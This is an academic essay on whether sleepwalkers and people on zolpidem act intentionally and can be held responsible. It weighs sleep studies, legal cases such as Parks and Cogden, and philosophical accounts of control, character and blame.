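Levy judged Parks by the standard of control that Fischer and Ravizza (2012) base on this capacity in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*. The action must come from the person's own reasons-responsive mechanism. A mechanism here is whatever process actually produces the behaviour, such as deliberation or habit. It must be receptive, meaning that the person recognises reasons through it, and reactive, meaning that it turns those reasons into a change of behaviour. A smoker who knows every reason to quit and lights another cigarette is receptive to those reasons but does not react to them.

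Their full account requires much more receptivity than reactivity. The mechanism must regularly recognise reasons, but it only needs to react to a good reason in one possible situation. The smoker meets the reactivity requirement if he would put out his cigarette on smelling gas.

The account is about what the mechanism would do in different circumstances, so we learn little from watching one uneventful episode. To find out how responsive sleepwalkers are, we have to lock a door, move a chair or tell them something, and see whether they change what they are doing.

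### A scale of flexibility

One of Baldini and colleagues' patients experienced being late for work, with coworkers waiting in the street. Suppose this patient gets up and heads for the front door. The patient could respond to the surroundings with any of five degrees of flexibility.

| Degree of flexibility | What the sleeper might do |
|---|---|
| Reflex | Pulls a foot back from a cold floor |
| Cue-triggered script | Sees the door handle, turns it and walks through, whatever is on the other side |
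| Correction for obstacles | Steps round a chair that is not usually there |
| Switching means | Finds the front door locked and leaves by the kitchen window |
| Giving up the goal for a good reason | Hears that it is Sunday and goes back to bed |

The middle position predicts that sleepwalkers can follow scripts and make corrections they have learned through practice. If they often switched to means they had never practised, that would count against this position. Climbing through the kitchen window when the door is locked would not count if the sleepwalker regularly locks himself out and has learned to get in that way.

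People who think that sleepwalkers perform real actions need evidence that sleepwalkers at least sometimes try another approach when one fails. Davidson's test does not strictly require this, since a want and a belief can cause a single rigid movement. But if a sleeper keeps pushing at a locked door, we have little reason to think that a belief about how to get out is guiding him. Sleepers do not also have to give up goals for moral reasons, just as a cat can try another route to a bird without any idea that it should leave the bird alone.

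Most arguments that sleepwalkers do not act concern what the sleeper experiences or knows, so they are compatible with very flexible behaviour. The exception is the comparison with an anarchic hand, which works only if nothing the sleeper knows can affect the behaviour. It would fail if, for example, a sleepwalker went back to bed because they knew it was Sunday.

For sleepers who act on dreams, we would have to apply the scale to the dream. Suppose a man with REM sleep behaviour disorder (RBD) dreams that he punches a burglar, sees the burglar duck and starts kicking. He has switched means, but his wife sees only a man thrashing about in bed. He responds very poorly to the real room. *Violence in sleep*, by Siclari, Khatami and colleagues, reports that patients with RBD hit walls and furniture or fall out of bed, sometimes breaking bones.

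### A practised sequence repeated in sleep

The most direct evidence that sleepwalkers can perform a learned sequence of movements comes from *Evidence for the Re-Enactment of a Recently Learned Behavior during Sleepwalking* (Oudiette, Constantinescu and colleagues, 2011). The researchers taught a series of arm movements to 19 sleepwalkers, 20 people with RBD and 18 healthy people, then filmed them asleep.

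Participants sat in front of a screen with four coloured buttons about 50 cm apart. When a coloured rectangle appeared, they pressed the matching button as fast as they could, using the left hand for blue and green and the right for red and yellow. The colours followed a fixed order of eight, which the researchers did not mention. Some movements were awkward, with crossed arms or bent wrists, so that nobody would mistake them for ordinary parasomnia gestures. Each person made 320 presses in training at 6 p.m. and 400 more in a test at 8 p.m., including one block in random order. They took the same test the next morning. All three groups had improved more on the fixed order than on the random one, so they had learned the sequence and not just become quicker at pressing buttons.

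One sleepwalker appeared to repeat part of the task. Just before 1 a.m. on her second night in the laboratory, she startled out of deep NREM sleep, opened her eyes, stood up, lay down again and whispered. She raised her left arm with the hand stretched out as the task required, then her right arm with the fingers spread. She held still for about two seconds, then slowly pressed down with her right hand, her left and her right again, as if on buttons. In the morning she felt that she had dreamed but could not say what about.

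To check this impression, Oudiette and colleagues asked 11 judges who did not know the study's purpose to rate 113 clips of sleepwalking. The judges compared each clip with a film of an awake person lying in bed and performing the sequence from memory, and scored the resemblance from 0 to 10. The woman's clip averaged 7.2. No other clip reached 5, and most scored below 2.

On average, the judges gave lower scores to clips of sleepwalkers who had never done the task than to clips of trained sleepwalkers, and the difference remained when Oudiette and colleagues left out the woman's clip. The training may therefore have slightly affected the other trained sleepwalkers' movements. But the clips of trained sleepwalkers came from only 14 people, so a few with unusual movements could have produced much of the difference.

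The woman's movements are good evidence that something learned the day before can reappear in an episode, because she holds her arms and hands in an odd position that belongs to the task whatever the order of the colours. They are weaker evidence that she was repeating the fixed sequence. Right, left, right occurs twice in that sequence of eight, but it would also occur often in a random order.

The case also doesn't fit Levy's theory of scripts neatly. A script needs a cue, and there was no screen or button in front of her, so something inside her brain must have started the movements. Oudiette and colleagues suggest that her brain was replaying recent experience to strengthen memories, as sleeping brains do. Researchers have observed this replay in the neurons of rats and birds. But she may have been dreaming about the task and pressing buttons that she thought were there. One of the healthy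 participants dreamed of tapping the buttons and worrying about getting the colours in the right order.

One case can show that this kind of repetition is possible, but not that sleepwalkers are limited to what they have practised. Because nothing in the room changed, the case also can't show how they deal with change. Oudiette and colleagues saw no obvious repetition in the people with RBD, although they did not give those recordings to the judges.

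### How sleepwalkers walk when they are awake

Kannape, Perrig and colleagues (2017), in *Distinct locomotor control and awareness in awake sleepwalkers*, compared how 11 diagnosed sleepwalkers and 11 people matched for age and sex correct their path as they walk. All the participants were awake.

Each participant walked 1.8 metres towards a large screen, which showed a life-size virtual body copying their movements. They had to steer this body into a target. On most trials, the computer turned the body's path 5 to 30 degrees left or right, so participants had to veer the other way to reach the target. Afterwards they said whether the movement on the screen was the one they had just made. They only walked in one block of 88 trials, while in another they also counted backwards from 200 in sevens, which normally slows people down.

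When they only walked, the groups performed alike. When they had to count as well, two differences appeared:

- The controls slowed from 0.68 to 0.59 metres per second. The sleepwalkers hardly slowed at all, from 0.73 to 0.72.
- The controls became worse at noticing a turned path. The turn had to reach 16.5 degrees before they rejected the movement as not their own half the time, compared with 13.4 degrees when they only walked. For the sleepwalkers, the figure fell from 13.2 to 10.5 degrees.

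Kannape and colleagues conclude that walking is more automatic in sleepwalkers, and that the experiment brings out something like their state at night. The result for speed supports this, and it fits the middle position, since sleepwalkers would then need to supervise their walking less than other people do. But the sleepwalkers might also have kept up their speed by putting less effort into the counting, and the paper reports no results for the counting.

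The result for awareness is more puzzling. The sleepwalkers noticed more when distracted, although we might expect them to notice less if sleepwalkers lose track of what their bodies are doing at night. This may be partly because they became more willing to say that a movement was not theirs. While counting, they rejected 16% of the trials in which the screen showed their true path, up from 7% when they only walked. The controls stayed at about 6%. The sleepwalkers may therefore have felt less sure that they were the ones moving, but that is a lot to infer from 11 people. Kannape and colleagues urge caution because the sample was small and the experimenters knew who the sleepwalkers were.

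A later experiment, *Dissociation of motor control from motor awareness in awake sleepwalkers* (2022), recorded brain activity during a similar task. Sleepwalkers differed from controls when they did two things at once and when they corrected for turns too small to notice. This makes it more likely that the groups really differ, but the participants were again awake.

When the computer turned the path by only 5 degrees, participants in both groups corrected for most of the turn, yet more than four times out of five they said that the movement on the screen was their own. This is the most useful result for the scale of flexibility, because it means that people who are fully awake can adjust their steps without knowing it. Stepping round a chair therefore does not show that a sleepwalker is aware of the chair or has any reason in mind for avoiding it.

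### Obstacles, tools and conversation at home

Most of what we know about how sleepwalkers interact with real objects and people comes from reports by patients and their families. Of Baldini and colleagues' 45 adult patients, 31 had interacted with their surroundings during an episode. Their actions included checking whether the door was locked, using a mobile phone, raising the blinds and climbing on a bicycle in the garage, all of which require people to fit their movements to where things are.

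The sleepwalkers' corrections often failed, though. Patients walked into doors and tripped over a dresser, a glass and a dog. These accidents may be weak evidence about sleep, because bedrooms are dark and people who are awake also trip over things in the dark. A fair comparison would require awake people to cross the same room in the same light.

Sleepwalkers also use tools. Some of the patients had cut an electric cable or a sheet with a knife or scissors. They evidently handled the blades in the usual way, but on things no one would normally cut. We would expect this if an object triggers a practised grip and nothing checks what the grip is for. But a patient who mistook the cable for a snake would also have cut it.

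One sleepwalker might have changed methods when the first one failed. Baldini and colleagues report that a patient tried to take a door off its hinges, but they do not record whether the patient had tried the handle first. If the patient had done so and found that the door would not open, turning to the hinges was a new and rather ingenious way of getting out, and one that hardly anyone has a practised routine for. If the patient went straight to the hinges, the behaviour was strange but does not show a change of method.

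Conversation should be a good test of flexibility, because a sensible reply has to fit what the other person has just said. Twenty-nine of the patients had interacted with a partner or relative, 17 of them by speaking, sometimes in complex sentences. But sleepers can produce complex sentences without answering anyone, and the patients' histories do not record how well their replies fitted the questions. Children seem to respond less. *Sleep‐related disorders in children*, a review, describes children in confusional arousals as unresponsive and having difficulty recognising their surroundings.

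Laboratory studies have not filled this gap. Amacker and colleagues' rule that two correct answers end an episode excludes sensible conversation from the start.

The difficulty behind the rule is that a strong enough signal often wakes people. About half of Baldini and colleagues' patients could wake during an episode, for example because of shouting or the pain of a fall. A sleepwalker who stops when his wife shouts may therefore have woken up and responded to her while awake. Other sleepwalkers seem not to register such signals. According to *Violent and Complex Behaviors and Non-Restorative Sleep*, patients do not feel pain during episodes.

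### Violence after physical contact

Sleepwalkers seem to respond most strongly to other people when they are violent. In 2007 the sleep specialist Mark Pressman reviewed 32 medical and legal cases of violence during disorders of arousal. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine's *New study in the journal Sleep finds that violent behavior that occurs* summarises the results, which differ between the three disorders.

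| Disorder | How the violence typically began | Cases with provocation or close proximity |
|---|---|---|
| Confusional arousal | Someone tried to wake, calm or restrain a sleeper in bed | 100% |
| Sleepwalking | A sleeper who was already up met someone, who often approached or touched them | 40–90% |
| Sleep terror | The sleeper reacted to a frightening image while someone was nearby | 81% |

The provocation was often slight and the reaction far out of proportion to it. Siclari and colleagues note that sleepwalkers rarely sought out their victims. Pressman suggested that violent sleepwalkers might differ from peaceful ones only in having been touched or close to another person, so any sleepwalker might become violent in the wrong circumstances.

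That suggestion goes well beyond the evidence. A sleeper can only strangle or stab someone close by, so we would find proximity in nearly every such case, whatever caused the violence. Provocation is more informative, but the percentages combine it with proximity. Pressman also had no comparison group. Partners and parents must often touch sleepwalkers without being harmed, and unless we know how often, we can't say how much touching them raises the risk. The wide range for sleepwalking adds to the uncertainty.

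Still, the descriptions of how violence began give some support to Levy's suggestion that a sleeper takes the interruption of a script as a threat. The suggestion works well for a sleepwalker whose wife takes hold of his arm as he goes downstairs, and much better than it does for Parks. It works badly for confusional arousals, because in many of those cases the victim was waking someone who had been lying asleep, with no script under way to interrupt. Being touched or startled while half awake seems to be enough to trigger violence.

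### A mistaken reason or a triggered defence

A sleeper who lashes out when someone grabs him may do so because he believes he is under attack, in which case he is responding to a reason, although a false one. Or the touch may set off a defensive reaction directly, much as a puff of air makes people blink.

The brain evidence mildly favours a triggered defence. Siclari and colleagues explain that the amygdala raises or lowers the brain's reaction to threats, while the orbitofrontal cortex adjusts it to the social situation. If frontal regions are partly asleep, they may not restrain the amygdala enough. Siclari and colleagues also discuss a proposal that circuits in the brainstem produce inborn patterns of behaviour, including defence of the space around the body, but they acknowledge that solid evidence for such circuits in humans is lacking. A triggered defence would explain why a light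 touch can provoke a furious attack, although a man who really believed a murderer had hold of him would react just as violently.

Some of the cases look much more like action for a reason. In *R. v. Cogden*, the defendant had a vivid image of soldiers attacking her daughter. Trying to defend her daughter, she left the house, fetched an axe, went into the daughter's room and struck twice, killing her. Nobody had touched the defendant, and an inborn defensive pattern does not include going outside for an axe. In another case, a man's wife woke him by shouting, wrongly, that there were burglars in the house. He took a gun, went to the window and shot the night watchman. If he was still partly asleep, what he was told changed what he did, as we would expect if beliefs can guide a sleeper's behaviour.

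These cases are old, and our knowledge of them depends heavily on what the killers said afterwards, when they had a strong motive to describe a dream. Some other defendants in Siclari and colleagues' list claimed to have been sleepwalking and were convicted. The man with the gun may have been awake and frightened. The cases cast doubt on whether the triggered defence explains all violence in sleep, but they do not establish that any particular sleeper acted for a reason.

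Even a sleeper who acts for a mistaken reason may fall far short of Fischer and Ravizza's standard. A man who is awake might mistake his wife for a burglar in a dark hall and raise a poker, then lower it when she says his name. He is still receptive to evidence of his mistake. A sleepwalker who goes on hitting while his wife says his name has a reason of a sort, but cannot recognise the much better reason for stopping. Levy thinks Parks lacked this receptivity, which would help to excuse him but would not settle whether he acted intentionally.

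### What would show greater flexibility

There is good evidence that sleepwalkers can carry out practised sequences of actions, and many can fit their movements to real stairs, doors and tools. The evidence that they can switch to a different way of reaching a goal is only anecdotal, such as the case of the door and its hinges. None of these studies recorded a sleepwalker giving up a goal for a good reason while still asleep. This pattern is roughly what the middle position predicts, but hardly anyone has put sleepwalkers in a situation where they could show more flexibility.

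A simple first test would put sleepwalkers in a bedroom with two exits, one of them locked, that they had never practised leaving. Researchers could bring on episodes with sleep deprivation and tones, as Cataldi and colleagues did. A sleepwalker following a fixed routine should keep trying the locked door or wander off. One who crossed the room to the other exit would be switching to a different means of getting out. The researchers would need to record his brain activity throughout and use the recording to decide whether he was still in an episode. If they treated the sensible choice itself as a sign of waking, the experiment could never show a sleepwalker switching means.

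Researchers could test whether sleepers can give up a goal by telling them something that bears on it. For example, a patient who is hurrying to meet colleagues might hear over the intercom that they have all gone home. Because many episodes end with the patient going back to bed anyway, the test would need a comparison, such as the same voice reading out a weather forecast. If patients went back to bed much more often after hearing that their colleagues had left, and their frontal lobes were still producing slow waves, it would be very hard to maintain that they were only following a script.

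## Whether behaviour in sleep expresses the sleeper's own attitudes

Even if the patient hurrying to meet colleagues went back to bed on hearing that they had left, we would learn almost nothing about what the patient values, because people who hate their jobs also hurry when they think they are late.

Whether behaviour expresses a person's attitudes is therefore a separate question from whether the person's beliefs guide it. King and co-author Peter Carruthers compare a committed racist who makes a racist remark with someone whose insensitive comment is out of character. Both may mean what they say, but only the first remark reflects what the speaker stands for. On some theories, people are more responsible for an action the better it fits their values as a whole. Someone who holds this view could agree that Parks drove to the house intentionally and still doubt that the attack had anything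 to do with what he cared about.

### What sleepers bring with them

Sleepers use their own memories and skills, but these reveal little about their values, because people with different values, such as a locksmith and a burglar, can have the same knowledge. Fears can reveal more. The defendant in *R. v. Cogden* killed her daughter while apparently trying to save her from soldiers in a dream. Similarly, if someone with REM sleep behaviour disorder (RBD) strikes out because they are dreaming of defending a loved one, the blow comes from an attachment they also have when awake, even if it hits the loved one. Other fears, such as the fear that the ceiling is falling, are common to nearly everyone and reveal nothing about the individual.

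People also sometimes reveal more of their character when they act without thinking. Levy and Bayne open their paper with Plato's remark that even good men have a "lawless, wild-beast nature, which peers out in sleep", but they defend a milder idea. Their example is Janice, who ran towards a cry for help in a dark alley. She might say afterwards that she wasn't herself, because she would have done something safer if she had stopped to think. But she could be wrong about what sort of person she is, and her running may show her character better than her own opinion does. King and Carruthers mention Huck Finn, who believes he ought to hand over Jim, an escaped slave, but can't bring himself to do it. Some philosophers praise Huck for this, although he doesn't understand his own motives.

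But Janice and Huck are awake. Janice's running shows concern for others because she understood that someone was in trouble, and a sleeper may not understand anything of the kind. Levy and Bayne are themselves unsure how far to take the idea. They doubt that Janice would discover a violent streak in herself by killing someone in a dream. Plato's version also looks one-sided. If a kind man's violent night shows that he is secretly cruel, a cruel man's peaceful night should show that he is secretly kind, but hardly anyone concludes that.

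### Violence that seems out of character

Parks had no history of physical violence, and Levy and Bayne say that many other people who become violent in automatisms also act out of character. After reviewing violent cases, Pressman told the American Academy of Sleep Medicine that there was no evidence that people with disorders of arousal are inherently violent, and that sleepwalkers' violence against others almost never happens more than once. We might expect more repetition if the violence came from a lasting trait, although people presumably take precautions after a first attack.

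The other part of the case against expression is Schopp's argument that the states behind the violence are cut off from the commitments that would normally have stopped it. King and Carruthers go further, claiming that sleep had shut down both Parks's value systems and his capacity to make decisions, so that his actions "reflected nothing of his beliefs and values". This is too strong about his beliefs, since he knew the way to the house. It is more plausible about his values, but later recordings show a mixture of slow and fast activity in the frontal lobes rather than a complete shutdown.

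Even if sleep only removes restraint and reveals attitudes the sleeper already had, as people sometimes say of drunkenness, restraint is also part of a person's character. A man who often feels angry but never hits anyone is peaceful in the ordinary sense. If sleep disabled his restraint and left his anger, his behaviour would express one part of his character without the part that usually controls how he acts.

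### Daytime personality and behaviour in sleep

Most of the data on daytime aggression come from people with RBD. *Violent dreams may hint at why dreaming evolved, researchers say* (2005) reports a study by Fantini and colleagues, who asked patients and healthy people of similar age to describe their most recent dreams. Aggression occurred in 66% of the patients' dreams and 15% of the healthy people's. On a questionnaire about daytime aggression, the two groups had similar total scores, but the patients scored lower on physical aggression (16.5 against 20.4). According to Fasiello and colleagues, the patients with more aggression in their dreams tended to rate themselves as less hostile. Mark Mahowald, who helped discover RBD, said the study confirmed his group's impression that the dreamed aggression was out of character.

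Other researchers dispute parts of this account. Manni and Terzaghi (2012), in *Challenging the myth of REM sleep behavior disorder*, found no heightened aggression in patients' dreams, though over 80% of their patients were on treatment. They also suggest that the patients' mild temperament could be an early sign of apathy, which is common in the brain diseases that often follow RBD. If so, the questionnaire may have measured a temperament already changed by illness, and the dreams might fit the patients' earlier temperament. Disease could also affect the dreams. Bugalho, Magriço and Ferreira note that aggressive dreams in patients with Parkinson's disease and related illnesses have been linked to cognitive problems. *Dream Recall, Nightmares, and Aggression-Related Dream Content* again found more aggression in patients' dreams, but only 28 of its 102 patients supplied a dream, and the healthy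 group was about 30 years younger on average.

Patients' blows may express something about them even if they really are milder by day. *Dreaming Characteristics in Non-Rapid Eye Movement Parasomnia* included people with RBD, and the dreamer was never the aggressor in its small sample of dreams. Fantini and colleagues found that patients were the aggressors more often than healthy dreamers were, but most studies describe mainly self-defence. Many gentle people would hit a burglar, so a man who punches his wife while dreaming of one may be acting in character if we describe the blow as trying to fight off an attacker, even though hitting his wife is out of character.

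Baldassarri, Zambrelli and colleagues (2026), in *Psychobiological personality traits in adults with disorders of arousal*, gave a 240-item personality questionnaire to 39 patients and 40 healthy people. After correction for multiple comparisons, the groups did not differ on any of its seven scales, and no scale was related to how severe the patients' disorder was. They found no sign that patients were more impulsive, which they had expected from an earlier study of only 12 sleepwalkers and 12 people with nightmares, *Increased Reward-Related Behaviors during Sleep and Wakefulness in Sleepwalking and Idiopathic Nightmares* (Perogamvros, Aberg and colleagues, 2015).

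When Baldassarri and colleagues considered several scales together, the patients stood out as more cautious and worried, more sensitive to social approval and more persistent. Anxious people might well have frightening episodes, which would give some support to the view that behaviour in sleep expresses the sleeper's attitudes. But the study compared people who have these disorders with people who don't, and did not look at what the patients did in their sleep or measure aggression. To test whether violence in sleep reflects character, researchers would need to compare violent sleepwalkers with peaceful ones, ideally using descriptions from people who knew them before the violence.

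### If Parks had been a violent man

Levy and Bayne consider whether we excuse Parks because the attack was out of character. If so, that excuse would not cover a man for whom such an attack was in character. So they ask us to suppose that Parks had a history of violence and aggression, and that everything else about the night was the same. They think we would still not hold him accountable, or would hold him much less accountable than someone awake. A sleepwalker's excuse therefore can't be that he acted out of character.

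They explain this by treating character only as evidence about control. When a peaceful man attacks people he likes, the best explanation may be that his normal processes for making and monitoring decisions were not governing his actions. He is excused because he lacked control. A violent man could lack it just as completely, but his behaviour would give us less reason to suspect this. That would also explain why a court might reasonably look harder at a violent defendant's claim to have been asleep without thinking that violent people deserve less of an excuse.

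This seems right as far as it goes. If a man has a seizure and knocks his hated neighbour off a ladder, the fall may suit his wishes, but it does not express them, because they did not cause it. The violent Parks's behaviour could match his character by the same sort of coincidence. The case would be harder if Parks had long hated his mother-in-law and went to her house because of it. Then the attack would come from an attitude of his own, and many people would hesitate to excuse him completely. Levy and Bayne could still say that he had no chance to control the hatred while asleep. But their example of a man with a violent past does not test this, because it includes no link between his past and the attack.

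Levy and Bayne still give character a role. They conclude that sleepwalkers lack the right kind of control, which is "control that manifests character in a deep sense". A sleepwalker's behaviour may happen to agree with values he endorses, but those values do not control it. One reason they give for why automatism excuses is that the person starts actions she would not normally perform. That reason does not apply to the violent man, so they have to rely on the loss of control to excuse him.

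### Unconscious attitudes and blame

Levy later argued that conduct expresses a person's values only when the person is conscious of the facts that make it right or wrong. King and Carruthers reject this. One of Levy's examples is a woman who forgets her wedding anniversary and arranges to see friends, but puts on the necklace her husband gave her on their first anniversary. Levy excuses her for forgetting because her knowledge of the date, though it guided her choice of necklace, did not become conscious.

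King and Carruthers reply that people constantly evaluate things they are not attending to. At a party, you may hear your name in a conversation you were not following, which suggests that some process had been checking it for anything that mattered to you. The woman's mind may likewise have registered the date and ranked it below her plans for dinner. If so, her forgetting reflects how much the anniversary matters to her at the time, and her husband may have a fair complaint. They allow that this one lapse would not show that she doesn't care about her marriage.

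King and Carruthers still excuse Parks, because they think his capacity to evaluate was inactive and not merely working outside his awareness. Their verdict therefore depends on how much evaluation goes on during an episode. A patient who gets up to rescue a baby seems to have ranked the baby's safety above staying in bed. If that ranking was real, they would have to allow that the action reflected something the patient cares about.

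Hatcher (2022), in *Blameworthiness, Control, and Consciousness*, agrees with Levy that blame requires consciousness but changes the condition. Hatcher's example is Zac, who steals a bag that he believes belongs to a poor widow. In fact she is rich and had thrown the bag away. Suppose that Zac's belief about her poverty gives him pause, and that what moves him is an unconscious wish to impress his dead father. Levy's condition requires the conscious belief to guide what Zac does, so it would wrongly excuse him. Hatcher requires only that people act because of, or in spite of, a reason of which they are conscious. The argument for this runs roughly as follows:

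1. People can be blamed only for how they respond to reasons that they represent in some way, consciously or not.
2. Chimpanzees also respond to reasons, for example when they attack rivals, but only persons can be blamed.
3. Blame therefore requires responding to reasons in a way that only persons can.
4. What sets persons apart is the ability to reason, so the reason must be available for them to use in reasoning. Hatcher calls this being conscious of it.

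Hatcher grants that the sleeping Parks represented where his car was on the road, but denies that he was conscious of it in this sense. To be blameworthy, Parks would need to have been able to reason with something that counted against the attack, such as the fact that the woman in front of him was Barbara Woods; having experiences would not be enough.

One objection to the last step draws on the work of the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder. Persons may differ from other animals in which reasons they can represent. A dog that chews up a child's favourite toy cannot grasp that the toy is a favourite, but a person might respond to that fact unconsciously. Hatcher admits that one argument against this possibility is inconclusive, but replies that the objection needs an arbitrary restriction on moral theory. Even if the objection succeeds, it does not support blaming Parks, because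 there is no sign that he responded to a moral reason in any way.

Under Hatcher's condition, people could also express attitudes for which we can't blame them. Frankie kindly buys a coffee for a black colleague but, because of a bias she doesn't know she has, shows small signs of discomfort around him. On Hatcher's account, she is not directly to blame for signs she doesn't know she is showing. They could still reveal something about her. Similarly, a sleeper's behaviour could reveal a real fear or resentment without making the sleeper blameworthy.

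### Resentment without blame

Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci think there is a middle position between blaming Parks and treating the killing as an accident. They build on the philosopher David Shoemaker's idea of marginal agency, which covers people who are fit targets for some responses to wrongdoing but not others. In their view, full responsibility requires being a competent member of the moral community, acting voluntarily and causing the harm. Parks caused the harm but only partly met the other two conditions. They conclude that nobody should condemn or punish him, but that those he hurt may resent him to a limited degree.

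Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci ask you to imagine that Parks was married to your sister and killed your mother. You might expect him to apologise and try to make amends. They think he would be missing something if he was sorry but could not see why you resented him, because he thought it was all just terrible luck. Parks's wife left him four years after his acquittal, although they do not claim to know why.

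A critic can reply that Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci are describing regret over an accident. Bernard Williams discussed a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We expect the driver to feel worse than a bystander would and to want to do something for the parents, who may be unable to bear the sight of him. None of this makes him even partly morally responsible. Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci answer that Parks's case is different because he performed actions that grew out of his own worries and knowledge, whereas the driver merely caused the death.

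That difference is real, but it does not seem to justify resentment. Suppose a man cooks his mother-in-law's favourite soup to win her over before a difficult conversation, and she dies because a supplier had sold him poisoned mushrooms. He cooked the soup intentionally, for reasons from his own life, but her family would be wrong to resent him if he had no way of knowing about the poison. Resentment normally responds to ill will or a lack of regard, and Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci concede that Parks showed neither.

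The example of Parks's imagined family is most persuasive when he fails to understand why anyone is upset with him, but he is awake when he does this. His relatives could fairly resent him for brushing aside their loss, as they could resent a lorry driver who did the same, and still not hold Parks responsible for anything he did asleep.

Parks also had no reason to expect that he would hurt anyone that night. But we can blame someone who has already attacked a partner while asleep and goes on sharing a bed without seeking help or taking precautions. They made that decision while awake, so they are responsible for it whether or not the next attack expresses their own attitudes.

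## Driving, eating and other behaviour after zolpidem

Some people drive, cook or make telephone calls during the night only after taking a sleeping pill, most often zolpidem. Doctors prescribe zolpidem, best known by the brand name Ambien, for insomnia. US pharmacies filled about 26.6 million prescriptions for it in 2018 (US Food and Drug Administration [FDA], 2019). The drug is a useful test for theories of action because it can stop people from forming memories while they are awake. Someone who drives after taking it and remembers nothing may have been sleepwalking or may never have fallen asleep.

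### How zolpidem affects sleep and memory

Neurons quieten one another by releasing a chemical called GABA. When GABA binds to a GABA-A receptor on a neuron, that neuron becomes less likely to fire. Zolpidem attaches to the same receptors and strengthens GABA's effect. These receptors come in several subtypes, and *Insomnia in seasonal affective disorder* reports that zolpidem has about ten times more affinity for the alpha-1 subtype than for alpha-2 or alpha-3, and no effect on alpha-5. Pharmacologists believe that stimulating the alpha-1 subtype causes both sleepiness and amnesia, which would explain why zolpidem produces both.

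Zolpidem works fast, and its level in the blood peaks one to two hours after a dose, then halves about every two hours. People who go straight to bed sleep through most of this. But people can stay awake despite the sleepiness, and they can then walk about and talk while forming few memories of what happens. In one published case, a woman took 10 mg and 45 minutes later had a coherent conversation with her boyfriend about their relationship. He thought she seemed less inhibited than usual, and the next day she remembered none of the conversation.

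Zolpidem might also cause real sleepwalking. Ordinary sleepwalking begins in deep NREM sleep, so a drug that lengthened this sleep, or made it harder to wake from fully, could cause more incomplete awakenings. The evidence that zolpidem deepens sleep is mixed. Some researchers have found that it increases NREM sleep and reduces REM sleep, but *In the Zzz zone*, a review of zolpidem and the related "Z-drugs", concludes that they help people fall asleep without disturbing the normal structure of sleep.

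Shimoda, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Sleep-Related Eating Disorder among Japanese Psychiatric Outpatients*, suggest that zolpidem could produce a state much like sleepwalking by silencing the frontal networks that people use to control themselves, while deeper circuits for movement and reward stay active. As the drug wore off in the middle of the night, the person would partly wake, get up and eat. The proposed change in frontal activity resembles the frontal slow waves that Amacker and colleagues recorded in people with disorders of arousal. But Shimoda and colleagues questioned patients and did not record their brain activity, so the explanation is still a hypothesis for zolpidem.

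### What people do after taking it

*Fast-Acting Sublingual Zolpidem for Middle-of-the-Night Wakefulness* lists cooking, eating, shopping and holding conversations among the behaviours that can follow zolpidem use, and people usually don't remember them afterwards. In Levy's example, a woman who had taken zolpidem logged on and emailed dinner invitations with odd grammar and punctuation.

Eating is easier to document than most of these activities because it leaves a mess. People with sleep-related eating disorder repeatedly eat during partial awakenings and remember little or nothing of it. *Current evidence and future perspectives in the exploration of sleep-related eating disorder* includes two cases involving zolpidem. A 45-year-old man started sleepwalking and eating at night after ten days on 10 mg. A 71-year-old man on 12.5 mg of a slow-release version opened windows, walked out of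 his house and ate, and remembered none of it. Both stopped eating at night when they stopped taking the drug. Shimoda and colleagues report that this happens in most published cases, which is good evidence that zolpidem contributes to the behaviour. It does not show whether these people were asleep, because if the drug had made them eat while awake and then forget, that would also have ended when they stopped taking it.

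In one case involving phone calls, the caller was almost certainly awake. In *Kelly v. Salt Lake City Civil Service Commission*, a police officer took several tablets after work and deliberately stayed up to play video games. She then made crank calls to police dispatch, including a false report of a fire behind her home. When she lost her job, she argued that the drug had made her actions involuntary. The court answered that she had chosen to exceed her prescribed dose and to stay awake.

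Violence is rarer and harder to interpret. Jacob, Dore and colleagues (2024), in *Risks Associated with Prescribing Zolpidem*, describe a woman in her sixties, with no history of violence, who stabbed her granddaughter and had an impaired memory of it. She was taking only 5 mg of zolpidem. But she was also taking two antidepressants and had a history of depression with psychotic symptoms, so it is hard to say how much zolpidem contributed to the attack.

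### The 2019 warning and the search for a rate

In April 2019 the FDA required a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, for zolpidem and two similar drugs, eszopiclone and zaleplon. It had found 66 cases since 1992 in which people did something complex while not fully awake and died (20 cases) or were seriously injured (46 cases). The cases included 22 falls with serious injuries, four fatal car crashes and one homicide. Other people drowned, froze, were burned or shot themselves. Most of the survivors did not remember the episode.

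The FDA noted that such behaviour can follow a single tablet at the lowest recommended dose, with or without alcohol. It also told doctors not to prescribe these drugs to anyone who had already had an episode on one of them. Harbourt, Nevo and colleagues (2020), in *Association of eszopiclone, zaleplon, or zolpidem with complex sleep behaviors*, found that in 22 of the same 66 cases the person had had an earlier episode on one of the drugs.

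Sixty-six cases in 26 years are very few compared with tens of millions of prescriptions a year. But they include only serious harm that somebody reported, so they can't be used to estimate how often people get up and do things after taking these drugs. They also don't show that zolpidem is worse than the other two drugs. Zolpidem accounted for 61 of the cases (92%), but also for about 89% of the prescriptions for the three drugs in 2018. A World Health Organization database also includes only reported cases, so it can't be used to estimate frequency either. Merino, Gérard and colleagues (2022), in *Medications as a Trigger of Sleep-Related Eating Disorder*, found 676 reports of drug-related sleep eating in it, and 243 of them involved zolpidem.

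Estimating how common these behaviours are requires surveying people who take the drug. Shimoda and colleagues surveyed 157 psychiatric outpatients in Japan, each taking one of four short-acting sleeping pills. Fourteen (8.9%) met the criteria for sleep-related eating disorder, and half of those ate in their sleep four to nine times a month. Only three patients reported sleepwalking, one of whom also ate while asleep. Twelve of the 75 patients on zolpidem had the eating disorder, compared with two of the 82 on the other drugs. After adjustment for dose, age and sex, the odds were about six times higher with zolpidem, but with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be from 1.6 to 34 times higher.

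These patients may not be typical of people who take sleeping pills, since most had depression or another mood disorder. A survey of young adults cited by Shimoda and colleagues found sleep eating in only 2.2%. Two early studies of people taking zolpidem found sleepwalking and similar behaviour in 1% or less, whereas Aiken, in *The Carlat Report*, a newsletter for psychiatrists, gives 3–15% for complex behaviour on Z-drugs. Much of this variation is probably because researchers count different behaviours and survey different groups. None of these figures measures how often people drive after taking the drugs.

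The questionnaire in the Japanese study has another weakness. It asked patients whether they had found evidence of eating during sleep that they did not remember. A patient who had eaten a sandwich while awake but formed no memory of it would also find crumbs and could honestly answer yes. The investigators also had to confirm that the patient had been only partly awake, which is very hard to do without a witness when the patient has no memory of the night.

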